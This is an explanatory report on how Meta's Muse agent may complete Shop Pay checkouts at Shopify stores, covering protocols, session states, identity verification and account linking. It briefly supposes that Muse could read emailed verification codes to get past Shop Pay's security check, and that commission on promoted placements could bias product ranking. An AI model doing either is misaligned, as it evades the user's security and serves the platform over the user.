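# Shop Pay checkout in Meta's Muse assistant

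## Muse, Shop Pay and the September 2026 agreement

Muse is a personal AI agent from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. An agent carries out tasks for its user, such as booking a trip or ordering shoes, rather than only answering questions. Shop Pay is a checkout service from Shopify, a Canadian company whose software runs online stores for other businesses. It saves shoppers' contact, delivery and payment details so that they don't have to retype them at every store. In September 2026, Meta and Shopify announced that Muse would be able to pay with Shop Pay at stores that run on Shopify.

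Suppose a Muse user wants running shoes, and a store on Shopify sells a suitable pair for $90. Shipping adds $6 and tax adds $7.20, for a total of $103.20. Meta supplies the agent that looks for the shoes, Shopify supplies the store's software and checkout, and the merchant, which runs the store, supplies the shoes.

### Muse

Meta launched Muse in the United States on September 8, 2026. Users chat with it in a message thread. It is available as an iPhone and Android app, on the web and inside WhatsApp, and Meta says its AI glasses will support it soon. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, users can also name their agent, give it an avatar and adjust how it communicates.

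Meta describes Muse doing small tasks, like sending an email, and open-ended ones, like selling a car for a better price, lowering a bill, or adjusting a training plan as the user's circumstances change. The agent is powered by Muse Spark, which Meta described at the launch as its most capable AI model to date. Muse acts on the web by opening a browser that the user can watch, where it can fill in forms and negotiate for the user.

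The agent runs on a computer in Meta's cloud that serves only that one user, so Muse can keep working after the user closes the app. It comes back to the user when something changes or when it needs permission, for example, Meta says, to make a purchase. A user might ask for shoes under $100 in the morning, put the phone away, and later find a message from Muse asking whether to buy a particular pair. Muse also remembers details that the user mentioned only once, which could plausibly include a shoe size.

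Muse has a free tier and two subscriptions, at $20 and $100 a month. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Axios that the free tier should be enough for the vast majority of users and that the subscriptions help cover the computing costs of heavy users. Muse has no advertising, but Wang said Meta is exploring ways to earn money from commerce, which is relevant to the agreement with Shopify.

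Two weeks after its launch, Muse ranked first in Apple's App Store, ahead of ChatGPT, according to CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit*. Neil Saunders, a retail analyst at GlobalData Retail, told CBS News that this was an important part of the journey for AI and consumers, but not a tipping point. The ranking is weak evidence about shopping, since people may install Muse and never let it buy anything.

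### Shopify and Shop Pay

Shopify provides most of what a merchant needs to run a shop, including a website, a checkout, payment processing, an administration page for products and orders, and till software for any physical shops. The merchant does the selling. A customer who buys shoes from a small running brand may never notice that the brand's website runs on Shopify's software.

Millions of businesses use Shopify, according to *Shopify revenue gains 32% to $3.7bn as AI-referred orders rise 3.3x* (Rijo, 2026). Between July and September 2026, their shops took orders worth $119.1 billion, 29% more than a year earlier. Shopify's revenue for the quarter was $3.7 billion, about 3% of that sum, and it grew mainly because merchants sold more. This gives Shopify a reason to welcome shopping agents, because it benefits from a merchant's sale whether a person or software places the order.

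Shop, Shopify's service for shoppers, describes Shop Pay as a wallet. It holds an email address, a mobile phone number, up to 20 delivery addresses and up to 10 credit cards with their billing addresses.

When a person buys the running shoes without any agent, the purchase goes as follows, according to Shop:

1. The shopper selects the Shop Pay button on the product page, in the cart or at checkout.
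2. The shopper enters an email address, or signs in with a passkey, a credential on the shopper's own device that takes the place of a password.
3. Without a passkey, the shopper types in a six-digit code that Shop Pay sends by text message. Shoppers who have verified their email address can ask for the code by email instead.
4. The shopper reviews the order.
5. The shopper selects "Complete purchase".

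Shoppers save time mostly at the review stage, because their address and card are already filled in. Shopify's *Using Shop Pay* explains that the checkout shows the shopper's previously used payment method by default and lets them choose another. A shopper who returns to the same store on the same device can usually skip the code. Someone who has set up Shop Pay at one store can use it at any other Shopify checkout where the merchant has activated it.

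A shopper may have no account with the running brand, and may never have heard of it before Muse suggested it. If Shopify already has the shopper's payment and delivery details, the agent does not need to collect them again for each unfamiliar store.

Shopify's newest figure for the size of this network is "250M+ shoppers", from *Selling everything, everywhere, all at once* (2026), its June 17 announcement of new features. The figure appears in a pitch to brands that sell outside Shopify and can now offer Shop Pay too. Shopify does not define "shoppers" there, but the figure most likely counts people with saved details rather than people who buy something in a given month.

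### What agentic checkout means

Shopping assistants differ in how much of a purchase they handle, and only those that complete it should be called "agentic."

Suppose first that the user asks an assistant for running shoes under $100 and gets a shortlist that includes the $90 pair. The assistant may have found the pair in Shopify Catalog, a structured database of merchants' products that AI services can search. The assistant only recommends the shoes, so the user still has to find a store that sells them, choose a size, enter an address and pay.

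An assistant can go a step further and link to the merchant's website, where the user completes the purchase themselves in the usual way, perhaps with Shop Pay. Shopify reported that orders arriving from AI searches grew 3.3 times in the year to the third quarter of 2026. As Rijo points out, the company described the starting base as small and gave no number for it, so it is hard to tell from the growth rate how common such orders are.

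In the remaining case, the assistant also makes the purchase. It selects the shoes and the size, supplies the delivery address, obtains the total of $103.20 and submits the order to the store. The user never has to see the merchant's website. This is agentic checkout, in which software acting for the shopper prepares and submits the order. Kitson (2026), in *Meta's Muse will soon be able to complete purchases for users*, makes the same distinction between searching for products and placing an order on the user's behalf.

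Muse asks the user for approval before it makes a purchase, and the user may well check the product, size and price before agreeing. The purchase is still agentic because Muse completes the checkout once the user agrees.

The related term "direct checkout" causes some confusion. Shopify uses it for a purchase completed inside an AI service instead of on the merchant's website. Merchants can switch direct checkout on or off separately from product discovery. Retail Brew (2026) reported in February that shoppers would be able to discover and buy Shopify merchants' products entirely within ChatGPT or Claude conversations, though the purchases would still have to go through Shopify's checkout. The Paypers reported that some brands had begun selling inside Google's AI Mode and its Gemini app, and that Shopify expected to enable one-tap purchases within certain Meta products.

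If the shopper taps the button, a purchase of this kind is direct but not fully agentic, because the software prepares the order and the person submits it. An agent that operates a browser and fills in the store's ordinary forms performs an agentic checkout, but on the merchant's own website. Press reports often conflate direct and agentic checkout, so telling them apart requires checking who submits the order and where.

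### The announcement of September 21

On September 21, 2026, Tobi Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, promised "agentic checkout with Shop Pay on all Shopify stores" for Muse. The new information was that the arrangement would cover all Shopify stores. Meta had already listed Shop Pay as "coming soon" in its launch announcement two weeks before, while Shopify's own post about the launch described it as already available. Vaizle's *Shopify Adds Meta as an AI Commerce Channel in Agentic Storefronts* pointed out this mismatch.

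By using the term "agentic checkout", Shopify commits itself to the fullest of the cases above, in which Muse submits the order. The next day, Albu (2026) interpreted the partnership the same way in *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI*, writing that it would let the assistant handle purchases directly, as well as provide product information or recommendations.

"All Shopify stores" is harder to interpret. *Meta Muse partners with Shopify, gets blocked by Amazon* (Hutchinson, 2026) repeats the claim without qualification and contrasts it with Amazon's refusal to give Muse access to its site. But according to Shopify's *Shop Pay accelerated checkout for fast, secure payments*, Shop Pay is part of Shopify Payments, the company's own payment processing, and merchants have to activate it and can deactivate it. Lütke probably meant every store that offers Shop Pay,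 which would still be a very large number. A literal reading would require Shopify to bring Shop Pay to stores that do not have it now, and nothing in the announcement suggests such a plan.

Muse could already pay with Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe, before Shop Pay arrived. Link has over 300 million users worldwide, and more than one million businesses accept it. At those businesses, Muse pays with a method the user has saved in Link. At other businesses, it pays with a single-use card that Link issues for the approved purchase.

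Shop Pay therefore probably does not open Shopify's stores to Muse for the first time. A store that takes ordinary cards online should in principle also take Link's single-use card, so Muse could perhaps have bought the $90 shoes on the day it launched. Shop Pay adds less than some headlines suggest, but people who have their details in Shop Pay and have never used Link would not need to set up a second wallet. Shopify also gets to supply the payment method as well as the store, which fits its insistence that purchases in AI chats go through its own checkout. It is unclear how many people gain, because many of Shop Pay's 250 million shoppers may be among Link's 300 million users, and Muse is available only in the United States.

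Meta and Shopify disclosed neither the financial terms of the partnership nor a timeline for bringing Shop Pay's agentic checkout to all Muse users, as Albu noted. They did not say whether any money passes between them when Muse places an order. Wang's remark about commerce revenue makes some kind of commission on sales conceivable, but it is not evidence that this agreement contains one. Meta might equally have accepted Shop Pay without payment to make Muse more useful.

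Technical details are also scarce. Shopify can already take orders from agents through the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), an open standard it developed with Google for messages between shopping agents and stores. The Paypers reported that Shopify had indicated UCP would power checkout in "certain Meta experiences", which may or may not include Muse. Alternatively, Muse could use the store's web pages in its browser, as a person would. It would then reach the Shop Pay sign-in, where shoppers use a passkey or enter a six-digit code from a phone, which Muse does not have.

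## From a request to a completed order

Meta and Shopify have not published the steps of a Shop Pay purchase in Muse. But Shopify documents how shopping agents in general buy from its stores, and Meta has described when Muse asks its user for permission. Together, these suggest how the shoe order would probably proceed.

Suppose the user asks Muse for running shoes in size 9, for under $100, that will arrive by Friday.

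| Step | Input | Action | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The user's message, plus anything relevant that Muse remembers | Muse works out what the user needs | Running shoes, size 9, under $100, by Friday |
| Product search | Those requirements | Muse searches Shopify Catalog or the web | A list of possible shoes |
| Choice of variant | The list | Muse picks a shoe, then its size and color | One $90 pair with its own ID |
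| Basket | The ID and a quantity of one | Muse asks the store to create a basket | An estimated total |
| Address and shipping | The user's contact details and delivery address | The store offers shipping options and Muse selects one | Standard shipping for $6 |
| Final total | The shoes, address and shipping option | The store calculates the tax | $103.20 |
| Approval | A summary of the order | The user allows or denies the purchase | Permission to buy |
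| Submission | The permission and a payment method | Muse submits the order and the store takes payment | An order number |
| Confirmation and tracking | The order number | The merchant sends an email and ships the shoes | Delivery updates |

Meta describes the approval step for Muse specifically. For the search step, Vaizle reported that Shopify makes merchants' products available to Meta through Shopify Catalog by default. The steps between search and approval are inferred from Shopify's documentation for other agents.

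### Searching for the shoes

Muse finds products in two ways, by browsing the web and by searching Shopify Catalog, according to Juozas Kaziukėnas, an entrepreneur who inspected the Muse code that runs on users' devices. He described web browsing as slow and fragile but possible almost anywhere, and he considered the catalog search exact. He posted his findings on LinkedIn about three hours after Meta announced Muse, and the marketing news site PPC Land reported them.

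A web page arranges its information for human readers. To find out whether a store has the shoes in size 9 for under $100, an agent has to open the page, tell the current price from a crossed-out old price or a monthly installment, and check whether the size menu still offers a 9. The next store's page will look different, so the agent has to work this out again.

Shopify Catalog holds the same facts in separate, labeled fields. The data that merchants share with AI agents includes a product's title, description, images, price and availability, according to Qikify, which makes apps for Shopify merchants. Shopify's spring 2026 release added details such as size, color and delivery estimates, as well as search by image, according to the third-party Universal Commerce Protocol Blog. Each version of a product, such as the size 9 in black, is a "variant" with its own ID.

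An agent can therefore match "size 9" to a variant, "under $100" to a price and "by Friday" to a delivery estimate. It can search hundreds of millions of listings, according to Shopify's *Build commerce agents with UCP*.

According to the Universal Commerce Protocol Blog, Shopify says that AI searches through its catalog lead to purchases twice as often as searches that use data scraped from web pages. Accurate prices and stock levels would plausibly help. But this is Shopify's figure for its own product, and services that use the catalog may also offer an easier checkout, which would raise the rate on its own.

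The catalog's delivery estimate is provisional. An agent can give the store a country, region and postal code early on, but the store needs the full address before it can commit to a shipping option. An item that looks likely to arrive by Friday may therefore arrive later.

An AI service can change the order of the products that the catalog returns. For example, Muse may remember that the user has wide feet and move a roomier shoe to the top. It may also add shoes it found on the web, or leave out shoes that would arrive too late.

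There can be commercial reasons too. Shopify's *Checkout MCP*, a guide for developers, mentions "promoted placements" in the catalog. An agent can earn commission on these if it passes the product's ID back unchanged. An agent that earns commission has an incentive to rank promoted shoes higher than the user would want. It is unclear how Muse ranks products and whether Meta earns this commission.

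### Filling the basket

After choosing the $90 pair, the agent has to select the right variant. If it sends the ID for size 8 by mistake, the store will still accept the order. The store's reply includes the product's title, which can help the agent notice some mistakes, but a title such as "Trail Runner" wouldn't show that the size is wrong.

Shopify's *Carts and checkout for agents* recommends using a cart while the shopper is still deciding and a checkout once they are ready to buy. A cart can stay open over a long conversation and gives an estimated total. Agents must identify themselves to create a checkout, but not to create a cart, and Shopify limits checkout requests more strictly.

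When the agent turns the basket into a checkout, the store copies over the items and the buyer's details. It may not copy discount codes, so the agent should send them again. Otherwise, the user may see a higher price at checkout than in the basket. Each basket belongs to a single store, so a user who also wants something from another store needs a second basket and checkout.

### The three checkout modes

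Muse then has to place the order. Kaziukėnas found three checkout modes in the client code, and PPC Land described how they differ.

In browser mode, Muse operates an automated web browser and types card details into the store's payment form. To buy the shoes, it would open the product page, choose size 9, add the pair to the basket, enter the address, read the total and place the order. This works at almost any store because the merchant doesn't have to prepare anything.

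It is also the easiest mode to disrupt. A pop-up could cover the size menu, or the store could ask for a code that only the user can receive. Merchants can also block agents, as Amazon has done with Muse, and Kaziukėnas expects most website operators to do the same to agents that browse. Brent W. Peterson, who writes about agentic commerce, commented under the post that an agent typing card details into a form looks like the spam bots merchants have fought for years. Still, a small running brand that blocks Muse may lose a sale, so Kaziukėnas's prediction may be too pessimistic for stores that need customers more than Amazon does.

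Stripe Link mode covers sites that already use Stripe, where Muse pays through a dedicated interface and so has fewer forms to fill in. At other stores, it would presumably enter its single-use Link card number into a form in browser mode, so the modes seem to overlap. Because Stripe ties that card to the approved purchase, the payment might fail if the shoes' shipping cost rose after the user approved $103.20.

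In Shopify mode, Muse exchanges structured data with the store through APIs, so it can't misread a page or miss a button. Muse sends the variant's ID and the address, and the store sends back a total. The mode can still fail if the store doesn't accept Shop Pay for a particular order or needs the shopper to do something on its website.

Muse chooses a mode based on what the store's software supports. In each mode, it first shows the user an approval request with the options Allow and Deny. A user who doesn't want any of the three modes can buy the shoes on the merchant's website.

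Kaziukėnas's findings are good evidence that Meta built these modes, but not that all three worked at the time. The Shopify mode was in the code on September 8, but on October 1 Kitson still described Shopify purchases in Muse as a future feature. Client code also shows little about how Meta's servers communicate with Shopify's.

Browser mode and Shopify mode may become harder to distinguish. *Shopify Extends WebMCP Into Checkout For Browser Agents* (Southern, 2026) reported on September 29 that Shopify had added tools for browser agents to its checkout page. WebMCP lets a web page offer these agents specific functions, so an agent can call "update checkout" instead of finding the right box to fill in. This could remove much of the fragility that Kaziukėnas described, at least at Shopify stores.

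However, Shopify intends these tools for agents that already operate in the shopper's own browser, and recommends its server-based tools for all others. Muse's browser runs on a computer in Meta's cloud, so it doesn't clearly fit either description. The browser would also have to identify itself to Shopify as being operated by an agent.

### Whether the Shopify mode uses UCP

Kaziukėnas inferred from the code that the Shopify mode is "most likely" Shop Pay over UCP. Meta's launch announcement did not mention the protocol.

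A fair amount of evidence supports him, beyond Shopify's remark about UCP checkout in some Meta products. Meta has had a representative on UCP's technical council since April 24, 2026 (Universal Commerce Protocol, *Announcements*, 2026). Shopify's *Shop Pay payment handler specification*, its main instructions for agents paying with Shop Pay, is written for UCP and mentions a ready-made skill for "Personal Agents", a term Meta also uses for Muse. Shopify also advertises Shop Pay through UCP automatically on its merchants' behalf, which would make it practical to cover a very large number of stores at once.

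But Shopify's remark may have referred to a different product. In March 2026, Meta announced a test of one-tap checkout for people who click ads on Facebook and Instagram. Meta planned to add a Shopify integration, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta tests AI-powered product summaries and one-tap checkout on Facebook and Instagram* (2026).

Meta is also involved in a rival standard, the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP). Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* lists Meta as one of ACP's creators, along with Stripe and OpenAI. Stripe's checkout for Facebook ads is built on ACP, so Meta doesn't use UCP for everything.

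UCP still seems the most likely protocol for Shop Pay in Muse, because the stores run on Shopify's software and Shopify has built its tools for agents around UCP. But Meta may not use UCP directly. Shopify recommends that most agents start with Shop MCP, a Shopify-hosted service that can search for products, build baskets and accept Shop Pay.

The choice of protocol may matter little to the person buying shoes, because an agent also creates, updates and completes a checkout session under ACP.

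### Creating and updating a checkout session

A checkout session is the store's record of a purchase in progress. Under UCP, an agent can create, read, update, complete or cancel a session. It can do this with ordinary web requests, as Universal Commerce Protocol (2026) describes, or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. The current version of UCP dates from August 25, 2026, and Shopify has announced that its stores support it.

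To create a session for the shoes, the agent sends the variant's ID, the quantity, the currency and the buyer's email address or phone number. If it doesn't include a delivery address, the store can only return the $90 subtotal and a message that the address is missing. The agent then updates the session with the address.

The store replies with its shipping options. Universal Commerce Protocol's checkout specification, *Checkout Capability*, lets an option include the carrier and the earliest and latest delivery dates as well as the cost. The agent can now check properly whether the shoes will arrive by Friday. It selects standard shipping for $6, and the store adds $7.20 in tax.

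At this point the store's reply might look as follows, in simplified form. Amounts are in cents.

```json
{
  "id": "checkout_shoes_1",
  "status": "ready_for_complete",
  "currency": "USD",
  "line_items": [
    { "title": "Running shoes, size 9", "quantity": 1, "price": 9000 }
  ],
  "totals": [
    { "type": "subtotal", "amount": 9000 },
    { "type": "fulfillment", "display_text": "Shipping", "amount": 600 },
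    { "type": "tax", "amount": 720 },
    { "type": "total", "amount": 10320 }
  ],
  "messages": []
}
```

The merchant sets the total. The AI service must show every line of the total in the order the store sent them and can't replace the store's figures with its own, but it may check the addition. If the store sent the same three amounts with a total of $108.20, which doesn't match their sum, the service would have to display $108.20 but could not complete the purchase on its own. The Universal Commerce Protocol advises the service to reject the checkout or ask the buyer to review it.

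The user asked for shoes under $100, and the total is now $103.20. Many people would mean the limit to cover only the shoes, but some would mean it to cover the total. UCP can't determine which the user meant, because the store receives only the order. Muse would have to ask, or at least show the full total clearly when it requests approval.

Each update replaces the whole session, so the agent has to resend everything, including the parts that haven't changed. According to Shopify, the store removes any field that the agent leaves out. If an agent changed the address but left out the shipping choice, the total could differ from the one it had just shown the user.

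The store labels each session with one of six states.

| State | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `incomplete` | Something is missing or wrong, and the agent may be able to fix it | The store has no delivery address |
| `requires_escalation` | The shopper has to provide or review something | The store wants the shopper to choose a delivery window |
| `ready_for_complete` | The store has everything it needs | The total is $103.20 and Muse can submit the order |
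| `complete_in_progress` | The store has accepted the submission and is processing it | The bank is waiting for the cardholder to confirm the payment |
| `completed` | The store has placed the order | The reply contains an order number |
| `canceled` | The session has expired or is no longer valid | The user took too long to respond |

A session can move back and forth between the first two states as the agent and the shopper fill in what is missing. It can become `canceled` at any point before the order is complete.

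Expiry could be a particular problem for Muse. A session lasts six hours unless the store sets another limit. Muse is supposed to work while its user is doing other things, so it might prepare an order at 9 a.m. and get approval at 5 p.m. The session would have expired at 3 p.m., and Muse would need to create a new one, perhaps with a different total. A basket would last longer but gives only an estimated total, and ideally the user would approve the exact amount.

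### When stock, price or shipping changes

The shoes may sell out while Muse is preparing the order. If this happens before Muse creates a session, the store may refuse to create one and reply that the item is out of stock. If a session already exists, the store should report the problem as one that Muse can fix, for example by replacing the black pair with a blue one in the same size. Software would handle this as a small correction, but the change might matter more to the user, so Muse should ask again before buying.

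A price change shows up as a new total. If the merchant raises the price from $90 to $95 and the tax rate stays at 8%, the tax becomes $7.60 and the total becomes $108.60. The store only has to state the current total correctly, so someone else has to notice that it no longer matches what the user approved.

In some Shop Pay purchases, the shopper confirms the order in a Shop Pay window inside the AI service. Shopify says Shop Pay later checks that the currency, destination, total and payment method match what the shopper confirmed, and refuses the payment if they don't. Shopify doesn't describe the same check for agents that pay through a linked Shop account with a reusable payment token. If Muse uses account linking, it may have to make the comparison itself.

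If the store doesn't deliver to the user's address, it returns an error and the agent can try another address. More often, a shipping option becomes slower or more expensive. If standard shipping would now arrive on Monday and express shipping costs $15, Muse can meet the Friday deadline only by raising the total to $112.20. The user never said whether the deadline or the price mattered more, so Muse should probably leave this decision to them too.

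Changes to an order, such as adding a product, can also affect whether the store accepts Shop Pay. Eligibility depends on the buyer's country, the currency, the contents of the basket and the merchant's settings. Shopify therefore tells agents to check again whenever the items, address, shipping option or total changes.

### When the shopper has to finish on the merchant's site

When the agent can't complete the purchase, the store returns the state `requires_escalation` and a link to its checkout page. The agent passes the link to the shopper, who usually finds the items and address already filled in.

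Universal Commerce Protocol distinguishes between two situations. In one, the store needs information that the agent can't submit, such as a choice of delivery window. In the other, the order is complete but the shopper has to review it personally. The specification's examples of the second are orders over $500, which wouldn't affect the shoes, and a policy for first purchases, which might, because the user has never bought from the running brand.

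The agent should fix any problems it can before it sends the shopper to the store. For example, if the phone number is invalid and the delivery window is missing, the agent should correct the number first so that the shopper only has to deal with the delivery window.

This handoff is the normal way for most agents to finish a purchase. Since spring 2026, any developer has been able to register an agent and use Shopify's tools without prior approval, according to the Universal Commerce Protocol Blog. But Shopify tells agents with general access not to submit orders themselves. Instead, they send the shopper to the store's link to pay.

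Muse would need more than general access to provide the "agentic checkout" that Shopify promises. In a comment on Kaziukėnas's post, reported by PPC Land, Manil Uppal, who works on commerce tools for agents, said that an agent needs approval first from Shopify and then from each merchant's own system. Uppal argued that this effectively limits access to the largest platforms. Meta is one of them, and the announcement suggests that it has Shopify's approval. The merchants' approval may come through default settings, since asking millions of businesses individually would be impractical.

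If the running brand required a handoff, Muse would send the user a link. The user would open it, sign in to Shop Pay if necessary, check the order and place it themselves. They would still have saved the time needed to find the shoes.

### Approval, submission and tracking

Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) lets an agent fill the basket and choose the address, but the agent must then pass the session to a "trusted and deterministic" screen where the user reviews and places the order. "Deterministic" means that ordinary software displays the details, so an AI model can't misstate them. An extension named AP2 Mandates lets agents complete purchases without this manual step.

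Muse's approval request may satisfy the rule. According to PPC Land, Meta's designers made the request a fixed part of the interface with explicit buttons, instead of letting the model word it. If the request shows the store's total and the user presses Allow, that is close to reviewing and placing the order oneself. The resemblance would be weaker if Muse asked earlier, when it had only the $90 price.

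After approval, the agent sends the store a request to complete the session, along with the payment method and a unique key. If the connection fails before the store's reply arrives, the agent can't know whether the order went through. It resends the request with the same key, and the store recognizes it as a repeat. Without the key, the user might receive two pairs of shoes and pay $206.40.

Payment may not go through immediately, because the cardholder's bank may ask them to confirm the purchase, for instance in a banking app. The session then stays in the state `complete_in_progress`, and the store provides a link the shopper can use to respond. An agent that can't display this step has to hand the checkout over to the shopper. This could be awkward for a shopper who pressed Allow and put the phone away, assuming Muse would complete the order.

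During this time, the agent can't change the order or submit it again as a new purchase. It should wait and check the session's state periodically. The newer text of Universal Commerce Protocol's *Checkout Capability* also restricts cancellation. The agent may try to cancel only when neither it nor the shopper can continue, and it can't treat the purchase as canceled until the store confirms the cancellation. The payment may succeed just as the cancellation request arrives, so an agent that assumed the cancellation had worked might buy the shoes again from another store.

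If checkout succeeds, the state changes to `completed`. The store's reply includes an order number and a link to the order, and the merchant has to send a confirmation email. The agent can no longer change or cancel the checkout session, so a user who notices they ordered the wrong size has to deal with the order itself, under the merchant's rules.

Shopify says it can send an agent automatic updates when an order changes, and that the agent can also check the order's current status. This would suit Muse, which contacts its user when something relevant happens. Muse could notify the user that the shoes have shipped or will be late. If Meta hasn't connected Muse to these updates, Muse might still find the information in the merchant's emails, provided the user has given it access to their inbox.

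### How Microsoft Copilot compares

Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, is the closest existing comparison. On January 11, 2026, Shopify (2026) announced an embedded checkout that lets people buy from Shopify merchants inside Copilot. The Keyword later reported that thousands of Shopify merchants were already selling through Copilot and that Shop Pay was "launching soon" there.

According to Qikify, ChatGPT shoppers complete the purchase on the merchant's Shopify checkout in a browser within the app, while Copilot uses a different process. Qikify also said that selling through Copilot was in early access and open only to US-based stores. Shopify's work with Copilot therefore doesn't show that Shop Pay will work the same way in Muse or reach every store quickly.

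"Embedded" suggests that Copilot displays a checkout within the conversation, where the shopper reviews and submits the order. If so, the checkout would be direct but not fully agentic, since someone buying the $90 shoes would choose a pair, see the $103.20 total and press the button themselves.

Muse, by contrast, might submit the order after the user has approved it and closed the app. This saves the user effort when everything goes smoothly. But if the bank asks for confirmation or the shipping price changes, Muse may have to contact the user before it can continue, while a Copilot shopper is still looking at the screen. Muse could avoid some of these delays by showing its own embedded checkout at the end, but the user would then have to do more of the work.

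## The payment and identity details Shop Pay handles

To pay with Shop Pay, an agent needs permission to use the shopper's stored details and must handle identity checks that Shopify designed for people. Shopify's general solution is to have the shopper connect the agent to their Shop account in advance.

### What a Shop Pay account stores

Shoppers can set up Shop Pay in the Shop app by entering a mobile number, confirming it with a code, and adding a delivery address and a card, according to Shopify's *Set up Shop Pay*. They can also save these details during an ordinary purchase.

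| Stored detail | Use in the shoe order |
|---|---|
| Name | The merchant puts it on the parcel |
| Email address | Shopify uses it to find the account, and the merchant sends the confirmation there |
| Mobile number | Shopify sends sign-in codes to it |
| Up to 20 delivery addresses | The store needs one to work out the $6 shipping and $7.20 tax |
| Up to 10 cards with billing addresses | One of them pays the $103.20 |

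The shopper may also be able to pay with Shop Cash, Shopify's rewards balance, or in installments. A separate company, Affirm, provides the installments under a contract with the shopper. Shopify (2026) says in its consumer terms that Affirm's terms appear during checkout, so an agent that offered installments for the shoes would have to show the user those terms. Shopify also requires people to own the payment accounts they add, and it can ask for more information before it lets someone use Shop Pay.

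Shopify has more information about shoppers than the wallet holds. In its consumer privacy policy, Shopify (2026) says it receives information about what people browse, search for, put in their basket and buy at merchants' stores, whether or not they are logged in. People who connect an email account to Shop for order tracking also give Shopify their receipts from other stores. A connected agent can read some of this information, although none of it is needed to make a payment.

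### How Shopify verifies a returning shopper

Shoppers can confirm a purchase with a passkey, a six-digit code or, if they have it, the Shop app, according to Shopify. Shopify's *Set up a Shop Passkey* explains that shoppers unlock a passkey with their face, a fingerprint or a PIN. Shopify's *Shop Pay verification code* gives a new device or browser as one reason for sending a code. A recognized device usually needs no code, and the Shop Pay button there may already show the last four digits of the shopper's card.

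These checks differ in strength. A passkey shows that someone has the shopper's device and can unlock it. A texted code shows only that someone can read messages sent to the shopper's number, and a recognized device shows only that the shopper has verified themselves on it before. Someone other than the card's owner could pass any of these checks, so the bank may run its own.

Emailed codes could be a weak point when agents are involved. If a shopper lets Muse read their inbox and Shop Pay sends a code there, Muse would be able to read and enter the code without the shopper's involvement. This would probably break Shopify's consumer terms, which forbid people to circumvent its security features or give others access to their account without permission. There is no sign that Muse does this.

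The user could instead enter the code themselves. According to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026), users can take over Muse's browser during a task. If Shopify then recognized that browser, later purchases at the same store might not need a code. But Muse would be using a fully signed-in browser, without the narrower permissions that account linking allows.

### Connecting an agent to a Shop account

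GeekRadar reported on November 24 that at sites that support Shop Pay, Muse users can pay with the details they have stored with Shopify. It didn't explain how users connect their account, and a search of Meta's and Shopify's help pages found no procedure for connecting Shop Pay to Muse.

Shopify's *Using Shop with personal AI agents* covers the procedure for other agents, such as OpenClaw and Hermes:

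1. The user gives the agent a link to the Shop "skill", a set of instructions for using Shop, and the agent installs it.
2. When a task requires a Shop account, the agent sends the user a sign-in link.
3. The user opens the link in their own browser, signs in and approves the connection.
4. The agent stays signed in until its access expires, and then the user has to sign in again.

By default, the agent only prepares a checkout, and the user pays. The user can also choose to let it pay within a budget.

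Muse probably can't use this skill under the published rules. Shopify limits it to personal use and prohibits services that collect data from more than one Shop user. Shopify also prohibits background services that read account data unless the user is directing the agent on their own device. Muse runs in Meta's cloud, serves many people and keeps working after they close the app, so Meta most likely has a separate agreement with Shopify, and perhaps its own connection screen.

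Shopify's *Create a buyer-linked token* describes a more technical version of the same process for companies that run agents. This version uses OAuth, the standard behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google". The company sends the user to Shop's sign-in page with a list of the permissions it wants, known as scopes, such as searching the catalog or managing a checkout. Because the user signs in with Shop directly, the company never handles their passkey or code.

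If the user agrees, the company receives an access token, which proves that the user gave permission. It exchanges this token for a grant that works at only one store and expires after 60 seconds. It then exchanges the grant for a token that identifies the user to that store for 60 minutes. These tokens show who the user is and what the agent may do. They are separate from the payment token, which is used to pay for the order.

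The short lifetimes limit what a thief could do. Someone who stole the running brand's token at noon couldn't use it at another store, or anywhere after 1 p.m. But if the user took all day to approve the order, Muse would need a new token and a new checkout session. It could get the token by itself if the user's Shop sign-in was still valid, though Shopify's guide doesn't specify how long that lasts.

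Linking is also part of UCP. It lets the store identify the shopper an agent is acting for. Otherwise, the store knows only which agent is making the request.

An agent with permission to identify the shopper doesn't automatically have permission to buy. Peter_Amadon asked about this on Shopify's developer forum in *How can a Token-tier UCP client obtain permission to call complete_checkout?* Another developer replied that Shopify had given their app access to the user's name, email address and phone number, but had refused it permission to manage checkouts. A Shopify employee then confirmed that an agent needs approval from both Shopify and the merchant. Shopify decides case by case, with no public application process, and the merchant must have enabled the agent's sales channel.

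Shopify similarly restricts access to the wallet. In *Looking for Shop Pay delegated payment client_id for UCP*, a developer reported that, according to Shopify's support staff, companies could not yet register themselves for delegated Shop Pay payments. Shopify's consumer terms require any agent to have written authorization and to give its name in every request.

#### What a connected agent can read, and how to disconnect it

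Shopify lists what a personal agent receives through the Shop skill:

- the name, email address and phone number in the user's Shop profile
- the default delivery address and phone number in their Shop Pay wallet
- their order information
- search results ranked for them
- their spending limit, if they have let the agent pay

Order information is the broadest item because it includes orders from any store that sends receipts to the email address the user has connected to Shop. Someone who connects an agent to buy running shoes may therefore also give it access to their online pharmacy orders. It is unclear whether Muse receives all of this information.

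Users can revoke a personal agent's access in the Shop app, where a "Connections" page lists the agents. Meta says Muse users can also disconnect a service at any time. Disconnecting should stop Muse from fetching new information, but Muse may still remember an address it has already used. Users can tell it to forget such details.

Shopify's *Log out everywhere from Shop Pay* also describes how users can log out on all their devices if they have shared a device or noticed unusual activity. It doesn't mention connected agents, so a user who distrusts an agent should disconnect it as well.

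### From the stored card to the charge

Suppose the user's wallet contains a Visa card ending in 4821, and Muse has access through a linked account. Based on Shopify's instructions for agents in general, the payment would go roughly as follows:

1. Shopify keeps the full card number in the user's wallet.
2. When Muse opens a checkout, the store's reply includes an ID for the saved card and a label such as "Visa •••• 4821".
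3. After the user approves the order, Muse sends the ID back to the store.
4. The store's server uses the ID to find the payment token and presents the token to Shop Pay.
5. Shop Pay asks the user's bank to authorize $103.20. The bank checks the card and reserves the money.
6. The merchant captures the payment, which means it collects the reserved money.

The payment part of Muse's message in step 3 would be very short:

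```json
{
  "payment": {
    "instruments": [
      { "id": "saved_card_1", "type": "shop_pay", "handler_id": "shop_pay", "selected": true }
    ]
  }
}
```

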